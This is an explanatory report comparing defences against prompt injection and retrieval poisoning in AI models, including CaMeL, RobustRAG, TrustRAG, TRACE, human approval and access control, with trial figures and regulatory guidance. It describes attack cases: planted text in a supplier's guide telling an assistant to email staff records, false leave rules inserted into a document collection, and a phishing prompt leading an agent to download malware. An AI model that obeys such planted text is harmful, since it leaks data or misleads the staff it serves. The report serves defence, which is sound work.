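Operators can also show the model which text came from outside. They may put tags around a retrieved document or encode its text in a distinctive way and tell the model to treat it only as information. A related method is to repeat the user's request after the document, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

Both methods require few resources, and GPT-4o completed more tasks with them than with no defence. But the task-completion figures don't show how many attacks succeeded, because an assistant can carry out both the user's request and the attacker's.

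David C says that marking makes injection harder, citing Microsoft's research, but doesn't expect it to prevent injection. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its tag, so a planted sentence that sounds like the user may still work when it is tagged as a web page.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to put the operator's instructions first, then the user's, and to disregard instructions in documents. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a small trial of this training with Llama 3.1 8B on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Before the training, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and the model completed 24.9% of the users' tasks. After training on examples of good behaviour, the figures were 0.9% and 31.8%. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, they were 0% and 28.2%.

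In this case the training made the model both safer and more useful. But the model still failed most of the easiest tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks only because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task either.

Other training methods do more harm to a model's ordinary performance. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper about a filter that shares its name with the security company, leaves out methods such as SecAlign because they made models worse at following instructions even when nobody was attacking. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that Google's training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making its routine work less efficient. Gavish gives no figures, but the low success rates of attacks on some recent models fit the claim.

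### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Filters, marking and training are all meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead limits what can happen if the model follows them.

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The quarantined model processes the outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks any rules the operator has set.

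Suppose the lecturer asks the university's assistant to find the name of a form in the supplier's benefits guide and email it to the personnel office. The planning model writes three steps: open the guide, have the quarantined model extract the name, and send the name to the personnel office. The planning model never reads the guide, so an instruction there to email staff records to a stranger can't add a fourth step.

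CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the truth of answers. The guide can still supply the wrong name. If the lecturer asks about her leave and the guide falsely lists eight weeks, CaMeL will pass on the error.

The most recent trial is by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, who tested systems in which one agent divides the work among several others. One of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. The researchers adapted AgentDojo to this arrangement and ran 949 attack tests on each model in each set-up:

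| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made the largest difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are capable enough to carry out an attack but often failed to resist one. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since adaptive attackers in larger tests have succeeded against every leading model tested.

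The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited how the agents communicated. When one agent included text from an outside source in its request to another, the second agent's planning model treated that text as an instruction from its user. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this gap, even if CaMeL protects every agent. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes outside data through a separate channel that the planning model can't read.

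The guarantee covers only the steps in the program. If the program contains alternatives, outside text can influence which one the software follows. The researchers also ran the tests without any operator rules, so the results don't show how well such rules would stop someone from misusing data within an approved step.

CaMeL also makes assistants less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, adding it to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

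Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model has to write the program before any of the data has been read. The researchers had to add a description of what each tool returns, and an institution would have to do the same once for its own tools. Some requests can't have a fixed plan. If the lecturer asks the assistant to deal with whatever her students need today, the right steps depend on what the students have written.

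### Human approval

An assistant can ask a person for approval before it sends a message or changes a record. Gavish lists user confirmation among the defences that ordinary software enforces, so planted text can't persuade the model to skip it. The person may still approve an action that the planted text prompted.

The AgentDojo trials ran without anyone approving actions, so they don't show how much approval helps. If staff reject a share c of the harmful requests, then

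P(harmful action) = P(assistant requests it) × (1 − c)

If the assistant requests a harmful action in 2% of attacks and staff reject 80% of those requests, 0.4% of attacks succeed. But the rejection rate could be much lower than 80%. The ICML reviewers who submitted planted phrases under their own names could have caught them but did not. Someone who approves dozens of routine messages a day will probably stop reading them closely.

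Approval therefore seems best suited to actions that are rare, serious and easy to check. For example, a clerk can phone a supplier to confirm new bank details before the assistant changes them. Approval does not prevent false answers, because the assistant takes no action for anyone to approve.

### A vote among passages

A poisoned document may contain no instruction, so defences against prompt injection can miss it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a method that limits the influence of any one passage. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

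The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote on a multiple-choice question. Suppose the lecturer's assistant retrieves ten passages, and an attacker can plant one of them. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, which leaves nine. Five say that leave is eighteen weeks, two contain an old rule of twelve weeks and two don't answer the question. The attacker can do the most damage by voting for the runner-up:

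| Answer | Votes from nine genuine passages | Votes after the worst possible planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen weeks | 5 | 5 |
| Twelve weeks | 2 | 3 |
| Eight weeks | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer wins whatever the attacker writes. In general, the result is safe if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

where the votes come only from the genuine passages. Here the difference is 3 and the attacker has one passage. If the genuine vote had been two to one, a planted passage could have forced a tie, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

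Most questions to an assistant aren't multiple-choice, and a simple vote would count "eighteen weeks" and "you get 18 weeks" as different answers, so RobustRAG can count keywords instead. Each separate answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, and the model writes the final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word.

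Xiang and colleagues calculated the share of questions that RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly when one of ten passages is malicious. With two small models, it was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% for short answers on the RealtimeQA set and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. RobustRAG did better than guaranteed against two existing attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time in every test.

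The guarantee depends on having enough genuine passages that agree. Xiang and colleagues took their passages from Google Search, which often finds several pages with the same fact. If only one page in a university's collection gives the leave rule, one false page can produce a tie. The guarantee also disappears when the attacker controls five of the ten passages. If most of the genuine pages still contain the old rule, the vote will select it.

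In tests by Xiang and colleagues, RobustRAG usually reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary questions and took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as a normal assistant. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that RobustRAG reduced accuracy and speed much more. In its tests with no attack, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as normal. HotpotQA requires combining facts, which is difficult when the model reads the passages separately, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design RobustRAG for such questions.

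### Comparing passages with what the model knows

TrustRAG first discards groups of retrieved passages that are unusually alike, because attackers often generate several versions of the same false text. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages and chooses the more reliable source.

Zhou and colleagues tested both defences against PoisonedRAG, using Llama 3.1 8B and varying how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

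| Planted passages among the five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 2% |

TrustRAG roughly doubled the running time and, on these questions, also improved accuracy when nobody was attacking.

But the bottom row shows why the results may not carry over to an institution. The assistant answered 83% of the questions correctly even though all five retrieved passages were false. It could do this only because the model had learned many of the answers in training, as it got 70% right with no documents. A model can't have learned one university's leave rule this way, so it would have nothing reliable to compare the false passages with.

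The search for similar passages would still work on private facts, but it does little against a single planted text. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 39% to 35%, and the comparison with the model's own knowledge lowered it to 4%. The search might also flag honest copies as an attack if an institution keeps the same rule in several documents.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

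Other researchers try to find the planted text so that the operator can remove it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which checks the retrieved passages before the model answers. It measures how much each word affects the probability that the model will begin a reply with a phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur across several passages, TRACE checks them again and may raise an alarm.

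At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary ones. In a small test of 17 questions where several honest passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. This is a problem for institutions because voting defences rely on the same agreement among honest documents.

TRACE looks for attacks that plant several texts. At the balanced setting, a phrase had to recur in at least four of the five passages, so a single planted document would probably escape detection. The operator also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial developers seldom give their customers.

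*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method for finding the text behind an answer that someone has reported as wrong. The assistant must keep a log of the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Software then hides short pieces of the retrieved text and runs the question again. If hiding one sentence in the supplier's guide stops the assistant from wrongly telling the lecturer "eight weeks", that sentence probably caused the error.

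This method works with a commercial model because it needs only the model's answers. It also lets an operator remove one sentence instead of a whole passage that may contain useful information. Cui and Liu report that, across two question sets, five types of attack and six models, it gave the best balance between finding the responsible text and not flagging other text by mistake. But someone must first notice that an answer is wrong, and by then the answer may already have done harm.

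### Control over who can write

The laboratory experiments on poisoned documents assume that the attacker can add text to the collection, so an institution can also defend itself by restricting who can do that. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls for security audits and checks on where documents come from. It describes three other defences as ineffective against poisoning: rewording questions, checking passages for consistency and filtering out improbable text. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that planted texts were often no more improbable than genuine ones.

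The university could have its assistant answer questions about leave only from the personnel office's pages. A second member of staff could approve each change to those pages, and the office could delete old rules when it replaces them. The assistant could still use the supplier's guide for questions about the supplier's benefits. These measures would take staff time, and the assistant would miss helpful documents from elsewhere, but the disgruntled employee with access only to a shared drive could no longer change the assistant's answers about leave.

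An assistant can't retrieve a document that isn't in its collection, and no trial is needed to establish that. It is harder to say how often a busy reviewer would approve a plausible false paragraph, and none of the trials of RobustRAG, TrustRAG, TRACE or RAGCharacter measured this. Restricting who can add documents also can't protect a mailbox, which has to accept messages from strangers.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

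David C argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection fully, because language models lack the protection that stopped SQL injection. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, an organisation can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and if it can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the task without a language model. Gavish similarly writes that indirect injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and OpenAI has said much the same.

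Those who are more optimistic cite the falling success rates of attacks against newer models and designs such as CaMeL, whose protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. David C's argument is about what goes on inside a model, while CaMeL's guarantee comes from the software around it. Planted text can still confuse the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the program. David C recommends this kind of safeguard and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on it.

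CaMeL resembles the standard defence against SQL injection in that the program sets the commands before the outside data arrives. But a database only has to store and return that data, while an assistant has to interpret it, so an attacker can still distort a summary even when every action is safe. The problem can reasonably be called solved for certain unauthorised actions in a well-defined task, but not for everything an assistant might write.

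The main disagreement is about general-purpose agents that read strangers' messages and decide for themselves what to do. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger was allowed to do. This would prevent most serious harm but also remove much of what makes such an agent attractive.

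People who reject so strict a rule have to rely on low success rates. For some institutions this may be reasonable. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 outside emails a year, one in 1,000 contains an attack, and each attack succeeds 0.2% of the time:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.2 successful attacks a year

With these invented figures, the institution would expect one successful attack every five years. It might accept that if the worst result were a misleading summary, but not if it were the theft of every patient's records. A determined attacker who adapts to the defence could also succeed much more often than 0.2% of the time.

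No one has shown that the problem is permanent, either. David C says only that this is "very possible", and the argument applies to models as developers build them now. Zverev and colleagues are trying to make models represent instructions and data differently. But until such work produces a guarantee, developers can only test a model against attacks that someone has thought of, so the NCSC's position is the safer basis for a decision.

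### What official guidance asks of institutions

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models. For example, a prompt in a phishing email could get an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware.

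The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks, with strict limits on their privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. The agencies also recommend isolation and human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* notes that the guidance focuses on systems with several agents, the kind of system in which Peters-Gill and colleagues found the gap in CaMeL.

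Isolation has the strongest trial evidence. Adding CaMeL to each agent cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. The evidence for monitoring is mixed, since detectors catch many attacks but also raise false alarms and miss attacks from people who adapt. Limits on an assistant's privileges and on which tasks it is given need less testing because they stay in force whatever the assistant reads. The trials described here give no success rate for human approval, so an institution that relies on it would do well to test its own staff with harmless fake requests.

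The European Union has made some protection a legal duty, but most of that duty doesn't apply yet. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The duty falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems.

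The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed these rules. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The rules start later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in 2028 according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

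Software that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but an assistant that only tells staff how much leave they have probably wouldn't. EU data-protection law already applies to both. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves that law in place, so the 2027 date doesn't excuse a hospital whose assistant leaks a patient's letter.
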